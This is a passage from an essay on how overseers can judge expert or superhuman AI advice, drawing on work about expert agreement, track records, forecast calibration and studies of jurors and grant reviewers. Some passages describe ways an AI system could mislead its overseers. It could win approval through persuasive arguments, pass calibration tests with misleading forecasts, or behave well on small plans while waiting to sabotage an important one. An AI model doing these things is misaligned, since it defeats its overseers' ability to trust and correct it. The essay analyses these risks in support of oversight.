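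The other cues don't compensate for this. An AI system's nearest equivalent to a credential is its test score, which is most informative when the examiners know the right answers or can see whether a solution works. For a superhuman plan, there may be no human examiner who knows the answer, and if another AI system marks the test, the overseer has to ask who certified that system. Training on reviewers' approval can bias an AI system towards whatever they will accept, much as a fee can bias a surgeon. Systems from different developers may share this bias if they learned from similar reviewers, so the overseer may have no unbiased adviser to compare them with. Developers also train systems on tasks that a program can check, such as writing code that passes tests. This reduces the reward for pleasing a reader, but only where such a check exists.

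Some training in the field would let an overseer catch cruder errors. It would also make the overseer like Nguyen's student, who recognises Scott's expertise because Scott's arguments keep seeming better on reflection. That is a good sign when a human teacher has not spent years learning which arguments the student will accept. But approval training teaches an AI system what people like the overseer find convincing, so its arguments could keep seeming better on reflection even when the system was wrong.

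## What agreement among experts and past records can show

Goldman argues that it is often a mistake to judge advice by counting the experts who agree with it. For example, a patient who can't choose between two doctors will often ask a third. If the third agrees with the radiation oncologist, the patient feels surer of her advice, and surer still if five more doctors agree. Goldman is more hopeful about past records, though novices can seldom get them. An overseer of AI seems better off in both respects, because the overseer can easily put the same question to a thousand copies of a model, and developers can log every answer a system gives.

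### Counting experts

Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A novice who has heard the guru's opinion learns nothing more by hearing it from his followers, however many there are. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru because they hold the same beliefs, so checking that each one is reliable isn't enough to justify counting them all. Likewise, a rumour is no more credible when a fourth person repeats it if all four heard it from one source.

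Goldman supports this with Bayes' rule. A person starts with some odds that a claim is true and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the new evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. When two experts, X and Y, both accept a claim H, the ratio is:

[P(X accepts H | H) / P(X accepts H | not H)] × [P(Y accepts H | X accepts H, and H is true) / P(Y accepts H | X accepts H, and H is false)]

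The first fraction is the weight of X's opinion alone, and the second is the weight Y's agreement adds. Suppose the patient thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and X is right 80% of the time. X's acceptance multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.8/0.2, or 4, so the patient should now be 80% confident in it. The weight Y adds depends on how often Y would agree with X if the claim were true, compared with how often Y would agree if it were false.

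| Second expert | Agrees when X is right | Agrees when X is wrong | Patient's confidence after both agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, right 80% of the time | 80% | 20% | 94% |
| Partly independent | 90% | 60% | 86% |
| Follows X blindly | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Follows X on some occasions, whatever the truth | 40% | 40% | 80% |

The expert in the top row is conditionally independent of X, meaning that once you know the truth, learning one expert's opinion doesn't help you predict the other's. Under Goldman's weaker condition, Y's agreement adds some evidence as long as Y is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong. If Y is equally likely to agree either way, Goldman calls Y a "non-discriminating reflector" of X.

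When Y agrees with X, a novice can sometimes find out whether Y could have caught a mistake by X or endorsed the conclusion without checking it, like a colleague who signs X's letter without reading the file. Y could have caught a mistake if they reached the conclusion without relying on X, as when a second pathologist reads the patient's slides before seeing the first report. The same is true if Y started from X's reasons, looked for objections that X had missed, and found that none of them worked.

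The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that novices may assume experts are independent unless they have evidence against it, which would let novices give weight to the number of experts who agree. Goldman answers that people who work in the same field very often learn from the same third person, and that novices can know this. His answer is convincing for doctors, who share textbooks and teachers. But their agreement is still some evidence, since even the partly independent expert in the table adds some.

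Dependence matters most when experts are divided. Two independent experts who are each right 80% of the time outweigh, by 4 to 1, five on the other side who all repeat one equally reliable colleague. Goldman allows that a novice may be justified in siding with the majority when nearly all the experts agree and each reached the view with some independence. He thinks such cases are rare, and that when the split is closer, a novice will often know too little about who depends on whom to rely on the count.

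Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, rejects the principle behind this argument, that a novice who knows several opinions depend entirely on each other should count only one of them. He holds that the principle is not true in general and that Goldman's proof of it relies on an illegitimate assumption. He agrees that siding with the majority of experts is often a bad idea, but gives a qualified defence of it.

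Followers can add evidence in at least one way, because their choice of leader may itself be evidence that the leader is good. Suppose a patient thinks a specialist is equally likely to be good, and right 90% of the time, or to be guessing, and right half the time. He should then be 70% confident in her advice. He later learns that another doctor, who has seen how her patients did, follows her on everything, and that a good specialist is three times as likely as a guesser to win such a follower. The chance that she is good rises to 75%, and his confidence in her advice rises to 80%, even though the follower never considered his case.

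Goldman's formula gives the same answer, because the follower is now more likely to be agreeing with someone who is right. The example is therefore consistent with the formula, but it shows that a novice can't conclude from copying alone that followers add no evidence. The follower's choice of leader is evidence, but once the patient has taken it into account, he learns nothing more when the follower repeats the specialist's latest opinion.

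Followers may also have copied each other's choice. Coady draws on economists' work on information cascades, in which people decide one after another and can see what earlier people chose. If the first two patients choose the same surgeon, a third may sensibly follow them even if her own information favours a different one, because two pieces of information outweigh one. Later patients can reason the same way, so a hundred may end up with the same surgeon based on what the first two knew. Coady's defence of numbers is therefore most useful where people decided separately, and a novice still has to find out whether they did.

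### Many copies of one model

Copies of an AI model have the same weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. When an overseer asks ten copies the same question, their answers differ mainly through random variation. Comparing the answers helps catch slips that a copy makes only some of the time, but a mistake that comes from training will turn up in most of the copies.

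Suppose an overseer is 80% confident that one copy of an AI model is right. A second copy would agree with the first 95% of the time when the first is right and 90% of the time when it is wrong. Agreement then raises the overseer's confidence to only 81%. Disagreement is twice as likely when the first copy is wrong, so it lowers confidence to 67%. An overseer who consults copies should therefore pay more attention to occasional disagreement than to the size of the majority.

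Developers can measure these percentages on questions with known answers by counting how often a second copy accepts the first one's mistakes. They could also tell the second copy to look for objections and see whether it then accepts fewer mistakes. But a copy that catches errors in familiar problems may still accept a new kind of error in a superhuman plan.

Bowkis and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with bodies of research. They imagine ten papers by AI agents, each giving evidence that the next model is not scheming. Someone who treated the papers as independent would conclude that the risk was low. But all ten might assume the same theory of how AI agents behave, and if that theory is wrong, they could all be wrong.

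Suppose each paper would be favourable 80% of the time for a safe model and 20% of the time for a dangerous one. Ten favourable papers, if independent, would multiply the odds that the model is safe by about a million. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the papers share a false theory, in which case each would be favourable 80% of the time for either kind of model. The ten papers would then multiply the odds by only about ten, and a hundred more based on the same theory would not raise that figure.

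The shared theory is easy to allow for once someone notices it. Besides the agents' common training, Bowkis and colleagues point to biases that human reviewers share. A group of papers may be dependent on each other even when no two of them are. Dependencies can also change suddenly, for example if a new model can do something that many earlier papers assumed models could not. An agent could make the evidence easier to combine by selecting a few key papers for people to study, but people would then have to trust its selection.

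### How a novice can mark an expert's answers

Past records seem to avoid the problem of experts copying one another, since they test an expert's claims against what happened. But Goldman first has to explain how a novice with no usable opinions about the field could know which of those claims were true.

His solution is that a statement is esoteric only from a particular position. In 2000 an ordinary person could only guess whether there would be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to look up and see. The statement that there will be an eclipse then thus starts out esoteric and becomes exoteric. A novice who sees someone make many such predictions correctly can infer that the person has some special way of knowing, without learning what it is.

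Novices can judge repairs and treatments in the same way, since a driver can tell afterwards whether the car still stalls. Goldman adds that many of these successes are too specific to be luck. A doctor chooses from tens of thousands of medicines, and the engineers who first landed a spacecraft on the Moon had to find a workable series of steps among countless possible ones.

The novice also needs to know what would have happened without the expert. Goldman mentions this in passing when he says that a treated system should recover faster than untreated ones. This hardly matters for a car, because broken machines don't mend themselves. But a man who is alive ten years after prostate surgery might have lived as long with radiation, or with no treatment, so his survival is little evidence of his surgeon's skill. A useful record would have to cover many similar patients who had different treatments,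 and someone with statistical training would have to compare them.

### How much a short record proves

Suppose an adviser has been right in nine cases out of ten. An adviser who is right 90% of the time has a 39% chance of producing exactly that record, and one who is right 70% of the time has a 12% chance. The better adviser is therefore only about three times as likely to produce it. If the record were ninety right out of a hundred, the better adviser would be more than 100,000 times as likely to produce it.

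Short records are even weaker evidence when someone has picked out the best ones. Among a hundred advisers who are each right 70% of the time, about fifteen will get at least nine out of ten answers right. A novice who hears only about those fifteen will overestimate their accuracy.

Ruling out rare disasters takes a much longer record. If one in every hundred of an adviser's plans led to disaster, there would still be a 5% chance of 300 plans in a row without one. So 300 safe plans are compatible with a disaster rate of nearly 1%. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 with the same confidence would take about 30,000 plans without a disaster. Even then, the calculation assumes that the next plan carries the same risk as the earlier ones.

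### When everyone follows the best record

Long, accurate and public records can still mislead if experts use them to decide whom to believe. Huang's *Track Records* shows this with a computer model of scientists trying to find out how often a biased coin lands heads. They choose between six answers, from 0% to 100% in steps of 20%. Each round, every scientist tosses the coin once and updates their beliefs, some with larger random errors than others. They also predict the next toss, and they can all see how accurate each other's predictions have been.

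In one version of the model, the scientists rely only on their own tosses. In the other, they also give some weight to the average opinion of the colleagues with the best records. Some consult only the top 5% and others as many as the top half. Huang ran the simulation 600 times, usually for 100 rounds, and found that consulting the best performers made the community less accurate on average. It also greatly weakened the link between a scientist's influence and accuracy.

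Huang's explanation is that early records mostly reflect luck. Lucky scientists attract followers before anyone can tell luck from skill, and their errors spread. By the time records are long enough to reveal skill, scientists' opinions are so similar that they all make nearly the same predictions, and their records no longer distinguish the better scientists from the rest.

Huang tried two remedies. When scientists waited until the 51st round to consult each other, accuracy improved greatly, though influence again became a poorer guide to accuracy once they started sharing opinions. When half of them chose colleagues at random, accuracy improved less. Huang doubts that either remedy is practical, since real scientists often can't wait and have little reason to consult people with poor records.

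We can't learn from a simulation about coins how often this happens in real fields. Huang also mentions a similar model, by Bruner and Holman, in which people take longer to learn whom to consult, and they do well. In Huang's model, records were a good guide when the scientists worked alone. Records are therefore most useful for comparing experts who don't follow each other. If developers train AI systems on each other's outputs, the systems' records may become too similar to show which one to trust, and an early mistake could spread to all of them.

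### Calibrated without knowing anything

An adviser may give a probability instead of a plain answer, such as a 95% chance that a plan will work. One failure does not show that the forecast was wrong, so the usual check is calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. To measure calibration for rain forecasts, a tester groups the days by forecast and, for each group, squares the gap between the forecast probability and the fraction of those days on which it rained. The calibration score is the average of these squares, weighted by the number of days in each group, and a perfect score is zero.

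Many ordinary experts are poorly calibrated, meaning that the probabilities they give don't match how often the events happen. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, quote results from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected pundits' predictions between 1985 and 2005. Optimists gave probabilities of 65% to good outcomes that happened 15% of the time, and pessimists gave 70% to bad outcomes that happened 12% of the time.

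A forecaster can pass a calibration test without knowing anything about the weather. Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that some method of forecasting will, over a long enough run, bring the calibration score as close to zero as one likes, whatever the weather does. The forecaster must choose forecasts partly at random. Otherwise an adversary who controlled the weather could make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keep it dry the rest of the time. The theorem allows the adversary to respond to past forecasts, but not to see today's random choice in advance.

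The proof treats forecasting as a game against nature, which chooses the weather. If the forecaster knew nature's strategy, he could announce the true probabilities and be calibrated. The minimax theorem, a basic result about games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, then implies that he has a single randomised strategy that keeps him calibrated whatever nature chooses.

Calibration is weak evidence of knowledge, as an example from Foster and Hart's *Calibeating* (2023) shows. In a place where it rains every second day, one forecaster says 100% on rainy days and 0% on dry days, and another says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated. Foster and Hart recommend the Brier score instead, which averages the squared gap between each forecast and what happened, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. The first forecaster scores 0 and the second 0.25, where lower is better.

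The Brier score is good for ranking forecasters but doesn't show whether any individual forecaster knows anything. If rain were as random as a coin toss, 0.25 would be the best score anyone could expect. Foster and Vohra similarly point out that a tester could use a related score to judge a single forecaster only if the tester already knew how unpredictable the weather was.

An adviser who does know the probabilities can also mislead while staying calibrated. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) finds that an informed expert who has their own aims and must pass a calibration test may do better with untruthful forecasts that still pass. Suppose half of an AI system's plans have a 90% chance of working and half have a 50% chance. If the system gives all of them 70%, it will be calibrated. An overseer who approves everything at 70% or above will also approve the plans with a 50% chance.

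### Why a better test does not help

Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved that a large class of tests, including stricter ones, cannot catch the ignorant forecaster. His theorem covers any test that reaches a verdict after a fixed number of periods and is very likely to pass a forecaster who announces the true probabilities, whatever they are. For every such test, a forecaster who knows how it works but knows nothing about the weather can use a randomised strategy that is just as likely to pass, on every possible sequence of outcomes. According to Foster and Vohra, keeping the test secret doesn't solve the problem, because the forecaster can treat a secret test as a random choice among known ones.

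Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, illustrate the trick with a simple test that checks only whether the average forecast matches how often it has rained. The forecaster says 100% when his average is below the frequency of rain so far, 0% when it is above, and 50% when they are equal. The gap between the two closes over time whatever the weather does, so he can pass without knowing how to predict rain.

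They then extend Sandroni's result to tests with no time limit. The tester may collect as much data as they like, but must still be unlikely to reject the truth. They may reject a forecaster based only on the outcomes and forecasts so far. An ignorant forecaster who knows the test can pass with almost the same probability as an informed one.

The tester can do better by requiring a complete theory at the start, including what the forecaster would predict after every possible sequence of days. Some tests of complete theories pass a forecaster who knows the truth and fail any strategy an ignorant one might use. An overseer could similarly ask an AI system to say beforehand what monitoring should show at each stage of a plan if the plan is working and if it isn't. The theorems don't guarantee quick results, however, and Foster and Vohra note that one such test could take an extremely long time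 to fail an ignorant forecaster.

Passing a test by trickery may also take more computing power than a charlatan has. *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2009) describes a fast test that a forecaster without knowledge of the future could pass only by solving computationally hard problems, such as factoring large numbers. That is more reassuring about human pundits than about AI systems, which may be able to do far more computation than the people testing them. Foster and Vohra advise scepticism when a vastly more complicated forecaster passes a simple test.

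### Comparing two forecasters

A tester who has two forecasters and knows that one is informed is in a much better position. *Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) shows that a simple test can identify the informed one. The tester multiplies together the probabilities each forecaster gave to what actually happened, and trusts the one with the larger product. Suppose one forecaster gives rain an 80% chance every day, the other gives it 60%, and it rains on 40 days out of 50. The first forecaster's product is then nearly 100 times the second's.

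The tester needs no prior knowledge of the weather and can work out in advance how many periods are enough for any chosen level of reliability. The test does require that one of the two forecasters know the true probabilities. Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, add that an uninformed forecaster may still pass by announcing probabilities close to the true ones nearly all the time, but then it matters little which of the two the tester trusts.

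Comparison with a rival can show what a forecaster doesn't know. Suppose a coin toss decides in advance whether each day's chance of rain is 90% or 10%. For someone who doesn't know the results of the tosses, 50% is the correct forecast every day, and no fair test of a single forecaster could reject it. A rival who knows the results will forecast 90% on some days and 10% on others. If we multiply together the probabilities each forecaster gave to what actually happened, the rival's product will soon be much larger.

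Feinberg and Stewart's own method, the cross-calibration test, groups the days by what both forecasters said. If one forecaster says 40% and the other says 30% on the same days, the frequency of rain on those days can't match both. If they keep disagreeing like this, at least one of them will fail. An informed forecaster is certain to pass in the long run, whatever the others do. When an informed forecaster is present, an ignorant one will fail for all but a small set of possible true probabilities. ("Small" has a technical meaning here, taken from topology, and doesn't mean that the set is improbable.)

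These guarantees weaken if no forecaster is informed. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test will still pick a winner, and Feinberg and Stewart point out that it can't stop two ignorant forecasters from manipulating it together. At most one ignorant forecaster can pass a stricter version of cross-calibration, again with a small set of exceptions, but an informed forecaster sometimes fails it. This version also assumes that the forecasters don't coordinate their random choices, because otherwise they could act as one. That condition is hard to meet with two copies of the same AI model. An overseer can't easily know whether either system understands a superhuman plan, and so may not be able to tell which guarantees apply.

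Some economists have replaced the test with a contract whose payments depend on what happens. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) shows that when an expert can gather more information, such a contract may attract informed experts and deter charlatans. This might work for a consultant who can lose money, but it is unclear what an AI system would have to lose.

### A single plan and a patient adviser

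All of these methods need many similar questions whose answers eventually become known. A superhuman plan may be the first of its kind, and the overseer will be able to check its outcome only after approving it. The adviser's earlier successes are relevant only if the new plan resembles the old ones in the ways that matter. Such a resemblance is easy to accept for eclipses, since the same laws of motion govern them all. With a new kind of plan, the overseer may be unable to judge the resemblance and might have to ask the adviser.

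A record can also look good because a large loss is possible but has not happened yet. Foster and Vohra describe money managers who use derivatives to look successful for long periods while concealing the risk of such a loss. A manager who in effect sells insurance against a crash collects a premium every month until the crash comes. If the chance of a crash is 1% a month, the manager has about a 70% chance of going three years without a loss.

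An adviser who behaves well until the stakes are high can keep a good record without luck, unlike the manager, whose luck will run out sooner or later. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI system means to do harm. If a harmful system would sabotage one small plan in every hundred, and a harmless one would sabotage none, then 300 plans without sabotage reduce that 10% to about half of 1%. But if a harmful system would wait for an important plan, it is just as likely as a harmless one to produce 300 small plans without sabotage. The overseer would learn that the system is capable, but the chance that it means harm would still be 10%, however many more small plans it produced.

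## How well jurors, reviewers and managers judge experts

When an adviser's record is too short or too easy to fake, an overseer has to judge the advice itself or the adviser. Philosophers have mostly argued about whether novices can do this, while psychologists, economists and management researchers have watched people try. Their subjects range from students marking a grammar test to scientists deciding which research to fund, so the results give some idea of how much knowing more helps a judge.

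### Weak students marking strong ones

*Unskilled and Unaware of It* (Kruger and Dunning, 1999) is best known for the finding that people who do badly on a test think they have done fairly well, but another part of the paper is more relevant to judging experts. Kruger and Dunning gave 84 Cornell students a 20-question grammar test. Some weeks later they called back the 17 students in the bottom quarter and the 19 in the top quarter, gave each of them five tests completed by other students, and asked how many answers on each test were right.

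The strong students' marks tracked the true scores fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.66, compared with 0.37 for the weak students. On average, the weak students' marks were off by about 3.5 questions per test and the strong students' by 1.8.

Everyone then looked at their own test again. The strong students, who were actually in the 89th percentile, could now see that others had done worse, and raised their estimate of their own position from the 70th percentile to the 80th. The weak students, who were actually in the 10th percentile, had also seen better tests than their own, but their estimate went from the 61st to the 65th, a change small enough to be chance.

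A student who has a grammatical rule wrong will mark other people's answers by the same wrong rule, so marking this kind of test is much like taking it again. Novices who hear an expert's reasons have more information than these students had. The weak students could still judge quality to some extent, since 0.37 is well above zero. With only 36 students, the difference between the groups just passes the usual test for statistical significance.

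Kruger and Dunning's famous result about how people rate themselves has a statistical problem. Scientific American points out that people in the bottom quarter score on average at the 12.5th percentile, so they have a lot of room to overestimate. Suppose every student guessed the 62nd percentile. The bottom quarter would overestimate by 49.5 points and the top quarter would underestimate by 25.5, even though the weak students knew no less about themselves than the strong ones did. Kruger and Dunning foresaw part of this objection and replied that if the cause were purely statistical, the top quarter's errors would be as large as the bottom quarter's. But a general habit of thinking oneself above average would also make the bottom quarter's errors larger, as in this example.

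The objection doesn't affect the marking result, because there Kruger and Dunning compared students' marks with other people's real scores.

They also tested whether teaching helps. They gave 140 students ten logic problems, each asking which of four cards one would have to turn over to test a rule. Half the students then spent about ten minutes on a training packet, and the other half spent the time on an unrelated task. All of them then went through their own answers and said which were right. In the weakest quarter, the trained students judged 9.3 of their ten answers correctly on average, and the untrained students 3.5.

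Kruger and Dunning write that "the incompetent had become experts", which I think few readers of the numbers would accept.

The weakest students had solved an average of only 0.3 of the ten problems, so those who learned from the packet that they had misunderstood the task could average 9.7 out of ten by marking all their answers wrong. Ten minutes of teaching can evidently expose a misunderstanding when a subject rests on one simple rule, but most subjects don't.

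### Better answers that look wrong

Dunning later studied how people judge those who know more than they do. In the abstract of a talk on what he calls the flawed evaluator, he says that people often fail to recognise "high competence or genius" in others. He named this problem the Cassandra quandary, after the Trojan princess whose true prophecies nobody believed. People find it easier to pick out someone who knows less than they do than someone who knows more.

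For example, suppose a judge knows the answers to six out of ten questions and marks other people's papers against her own. Someone who got all ten right will get six marks, because four of the right answers differ from hers. Someone who gave the same answers as she did, including the mistakes, will get ten. Someone who knew only two answers, and made different mistakes from hers, will get about two. The judge correctly ranks the weakest of the three last, but she ranks her own equal above the best.

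Collins and Evans described this pattern when they said that people can judge expertise only downwards. But the judge in the example could do better without learning any more answers if she knew which four of her answers were guesses. She could then leave those questions out, and the best paper would no longer lose marks. So it matters whether learning about a subject also teaches people the limits of their knowledge.

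### A little knowledge

Reading popular science may do the opposite. Scharrer, Rupieper and colleagues (2017), in *When science becomes too easy*, compared how people respond to articles written for the public and articles written for experts. Their 73 German participants had varied educational backgrounds and an average age of 34, according to Fradera in the British Psychological Society's research digest. They had to imagine advising a friend. After reading the popular articles, they agreed more with the claims and were more confident in their own judgement. They also felt less need to ask someone who knew more, as Times Higher Education's *Public more likely to ignore experts if science is too easy* reports.

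Scharrer and colleagues call this the easiness effect. Some of the extra confidence may have been reasonable, since people presumably understood more of the articles they found easy. The study measured what people said they would do, not whether they made worse decisions. Still, a popular article leaves out most of what specialists argue about, and a reader can't see what is missing.

Nautilus' *A Little Bit of Science Knowledge Is a Dangerous Thing* (2023) describes a larger study in *Nature Human Behaviour* that used surveys asking the public factual questions about science. The researchers treated people as overconfident if they tended to give wrong answers when they could have said they didn't know. Overconfidence was highest among people with middling scores, because confidence grew faster than knowledge.

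The result for people with middling quiz scores may not count against a plan to give overseers intermediate knowledge, because a middling score on a general quiz is closer to what Collins and Evans call popular understanding than to interactional expertise. People who spend years talking with specialists are often corrected, unlike newspaper readers. A short course would carry more risk of overconfidence than those years of conversation, particularly if it used simplified material and nobody challenged what the students thought they had learned.

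### Jurors and credentials

Jurors have to choose between experts even if they don't feel qualified to. In *Complex Scientific Testimony*, Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996) showed 54 adults from the Princeton area a one-hour video of a civil trial. A man suing a company claimed that PCBs, industrial chemicals he had been exposed to at work, had given him cancer. A biochemist testified for him and an epidemiologist for the company.

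Only the biochemist's part varied. Some jurors heard that he had degrees from famous universities and had published 45 papers on cancer. Others heard that he had studied at obscure institutions and published much less. He also used either plain language, saying for instance that PCBs caused liver disease in rats, or technical language, with words like "hepatomegalocytosis". Four graduate students in molecular biology confirmed that the two versions contained the same information.

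| Language | Credentials | Jurors | Found for the sick man | Average estimate of the chance that PCBs caused the cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Strong | 12 | 91% | 96% |
| Technical | Modest | 16 | 64% | 49% |
| Plain | Strong | 14 | 64% | 53% |
| Plain | Modest | 12 | 83% | 70% |

Strong credentials made the biochemist much more convincing when he used technical language, but they didn't help when he spoke plainly. The differences in the bottom two rows are small enough to be due to chance.

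The verdicts are weaker evidence than the paper suggests. Cooper and colleagues report a p-value of 0.001 for the difference between 91% and 64%, but those percentages amount to about 11 of 12 jurors and 10 of 16, and the same test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.18. The jurors' estimates of the cause show the pattern more clearly, though these also come from a few dozen people, who heard no cross-examination and did not deliberate.

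Relying on credentials is reasonable when the testimony is too hard to follow, and Goldman would allow it. The first and third rows are more worrying, because the same expert with the same evidence was far more convincing when he used words the jurors were unlikely to know.

Other experiments have found that jurors fall back on whatever they can judge. *The Jury Expert* describes one by Schuller and colleagues (2005), in which mock jurors set damages in a price-fixing case. When the testimony was complex, they awarded more if the expert was a man. Palo Alto University's *Experience Trumps Science in Influencing Jurors* summarises research on forensic evidence in which jurors gave more weight to a highly experienced examiner but ignored whether anyone had tested the examiner's method. Test results would have been a better guide, because an examiner can use an unreliable method for thirty years.

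Larger experiments have found weaker effects of credentials. Gittings, Giffin and Salerno (2025), in *The Message or the Messenger*, ran three online studies with 1,853 mock jurors. The jurors read about a murder trial in which an expert with either a doctorate or a bachelor's degree matched DNA from a car door to the defendant. They thought the expert with the doctorate had more expertise, but the doctorate did not reliably make them more likely to convict. The best predictor of their verdicts was how satisfying they found the explanation. In the first study, each extra point of satisfaction on a seven-point scale nearly doubled the odds of a guilty verdict.

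This doesn't overturn the earlier result, because Gittings and colleagues did not vary how technical the testimony was, and no second expert contradicted the first. It also doesn't prove that good explanations change verdicts, because jurors who already thought the defendant guilty may have been more satisfied with evidence against him. In the third study, half the jurors read the same content in a hesitant, rambling style. These jurors rated the expert lower, but the style had no significant overall effect on how many voted to convict.

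Jurors can notice that an expert knows less and still agree with the expert about as much. Parrott and colleagues (2015), in *Differences in Expert Witness Knowledge*, showed 136 students a five-minute video of an expert who predicted that a convicted murderer would be violent again. The expert was well informed in one version and less so in the other. The students rated the well-informed expert as more knowledgeable (40 versus 36 on a scale from 5 to 50), but they agreed with both about equally and found the less informed one more likeable. The difference in knowledge was modest, though, and the students had no rival expert to prefer.

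### When someone points out the flaw

Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017), in *Individual versus group decision making*, came closer to measuring whether jurors choose the better expert. They formed 192 students into 32 juries and played them another trial about PCBs and cancer, with one expert on each side. One expert relied on a sound study of rats, and the other on a study with no control group, an unrealistic method of giving the rats PCBs and no peer review. The experts had similar credentials and fees, and the side with the better study varied from jury to jury.

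Thirteen of the 32 juries agreed on the verdict that matched the better study. About a fifth could not agree within half an hour, so only about half of the juries that reached a verdict got it right. The jurors did consider the science, since four-fifths of what they said about the experts concerned the content of the testimony.

In half of the trials, the lawyer who cross-examined the weaker expert also explained what was wrong with his study. After deliberating, jurors in those trials rated the weaker expert's credibility at 3.5 out of 6, compared with 4.4 in the other trials. They also rated the stronger expert slightly higher, so the explanation didn't simply make them suspicious of both. When the lawyer attacked only credentials, fees and past testimony, discussion tended to worsen the judgments of students who said they did not enjoy thinking hard.

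A missing control group is a flaw that a person can understand in a minute but may not notice alone. Jurors who had learned to check for a control group might have needed less help from the lawyer, and lawyers can't be relied on to give that help. The Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court* concludes that cross-examination and opposing experts only sometimes help jurors see flaws in research, and that judges and attorneys are also poor at assessing it.

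### Reviewers close to the work

Scientists who review grant applications know far more than jurors, but their own work is closer to some proposals than to others. A reviewer who works on the same problem as a proposal may judge its quality better, but may also want the field to get the money.

The economist Danielle Li separated these two effects using about 100,000 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, Li (2017) counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work. Li explains the test in a working paper. If related reviewers are better informed, having them on the panel should help strong applications and hurt weak ones. If they are merely partial to their own area, their presence should help both alike.

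Good applicants may simply be cited more, so Li needed a fair comparison. NIH panels have permanent and temporary members, and the permanent members have more influence. Li compared applicants who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members. The appendix to *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* shows that these applicants were of similar quality. Li judged quality by later citations to related research, which made it possible to assess rejected applications too.

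The study found both favouritism and better information among related reviewers. Love's *When the Experts Are Biased*, which describes an early version of the study, reports that each additional permanent member who had cited an applicant raised the chance of funding by about 3%. But a chart in the American Economic Association's *Do experts really know better?* shows that related reviewers' decisions also corresponded more closely to later citations. Li concludes that the better information slightly outweighs the favouritism, so replacing related reviewers with impartial ones might lead the NIH to fund worse research.

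Citations are an imperfect measure of quality here. Researchers in a field who are good at winning grants may also be good at citing one another, which would make their favouritism look like insight. The comparison is also only between two groups of scientists, so it can't show how either would do against a fluent outsider.

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran an experiment on the same question in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*. They recruited 142 researchers at a leading medical school to review 150 short proposals. Each reviewer scored 15 randomly assigned proposals with the names removed, for a total of 2,130 scores. The team measured the intellectual distance between a reviewer and a proposal by comparing the proposal's subject keywords with those of the reviewer's own papers. They counted a proposal as novel if it combined keywords that earlier papers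 had rarely or never put together.

Boudreau and colleagues found that medical researchers gave lower scores to proposals close to their own work, the reverse of the favouritism that Li found among NIH reviewers. Both results can be right. The NIH reviewers knew who the applicants were and were dividing money among fields, including their own. The medical researchers had less to gain, and someone who knows a problem well may see more that could go wrong. Boudreau and colleagues did not track how the proposals turned out, so nobody knows whether the harsher scores were more accurate.

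Reviewers also marked down highly novel proposals. Scores fell by 4.5 percentile places for each standard deviation of novelty, according to an earlier paper on the experiment. Some of those proposals may have deserved lower scores, since most new ideas fail. But the reviewers were accomplished researchers, so practising in a field does not remove the difficulty of judging something unfamiliar, and a superhuman plan might be very unfamiliar.

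Even specialists have trouble ranking candidates that are all good. Casadevall and colleagues studied grants that NIH panels had ranked in the top 20%, according to the trade magazine Lab Manager. The highest-ranked grants in this group were hardly more likely to produce highly cited research than the lowest-ranked. The researchers thought that panels could tell very good proposals from very bad ones, but could not make much finer distinctions.

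### Managers who came from another field

The manager of a large scientific project has to make technical decisions about work they have never done. In their 2007 paper, *They Give You the Keys and Say "Drive It!"*, Harry Collins and Gary Sanders discussed how this is possible. Sanders, the project manager whom Collins had talked out of the scattered-light explanation, was a particle physicist before he managed LIGO, and he later managed the construction of a giant telescope.

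Collins and Sanders argue that such managers combine interactional expertise in the new field with referred expertise, which is experience of practising one field that they use in managing another. Sanders had learned from his work in particle physics what it is like to build a large instrument, though not how to suspend a mirror. He knew, for example, how far a prototype can differ from the finished machine and how specialists sound when they are confident about something they haven't tested. He could then learn the language of gravitational-wave physics by talking to the people who worked for him.

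The account is plausible, but it rests on what successful managers say about their own work. It includes no comparison with managers who lacked a scientific background and no measure of how good the decisions were.

In a 2009 study of 55 British research universities, the management researcher Amanda Goodall found that those led by more highly cited scholars later improved more in national assessments of research. In a 2011 study of leading American hospitals, she found that quality scores were about 25% higher where the chief executive was a doctor. With Lawrence Kahn and Andrew Oswald, she also found that professional basketball teams won more games under coaches who had been outstanding players.

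Better organisations may be able to attract such leaders. A famous hospital can choose among eminent doctors who want to manage, while a struggling one may need an accountant to run it. The hospital study compared hospitals at a single time, so it can't rule this out. Its quality scores also relied partly on doctors' opinions of hospitals, and doctors may think well of a hospital that another doctor runs. The university study is stronger because the leader was appointed before the improvement. But a governing board that has decided to put research first might appoint a distinguished scholar and hire better researchers in the same year, and the scholar would get credit for the results of the board's decisions. Basketball teams play every few days, and researchers can follow a team as its coach changes, but a star may still choose to join a team that is about to improve.

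Even if the effect is real, it doesn't show that managers must have practised the particular work they judge. A heart surgeon who runs a hospital has never treated most of the diseases its patients have, and a historian who runs a university can't assess its chemistry research. Goodall's leaders therefore rely on referred expertise too. Goodall and Collins agree more than they seem to, since both think that having practised something demanding helps a person manage people who practise something else. Neither has studied managers who learned to talk about technical work without doing any.

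### What fluency adds, and what practice adds

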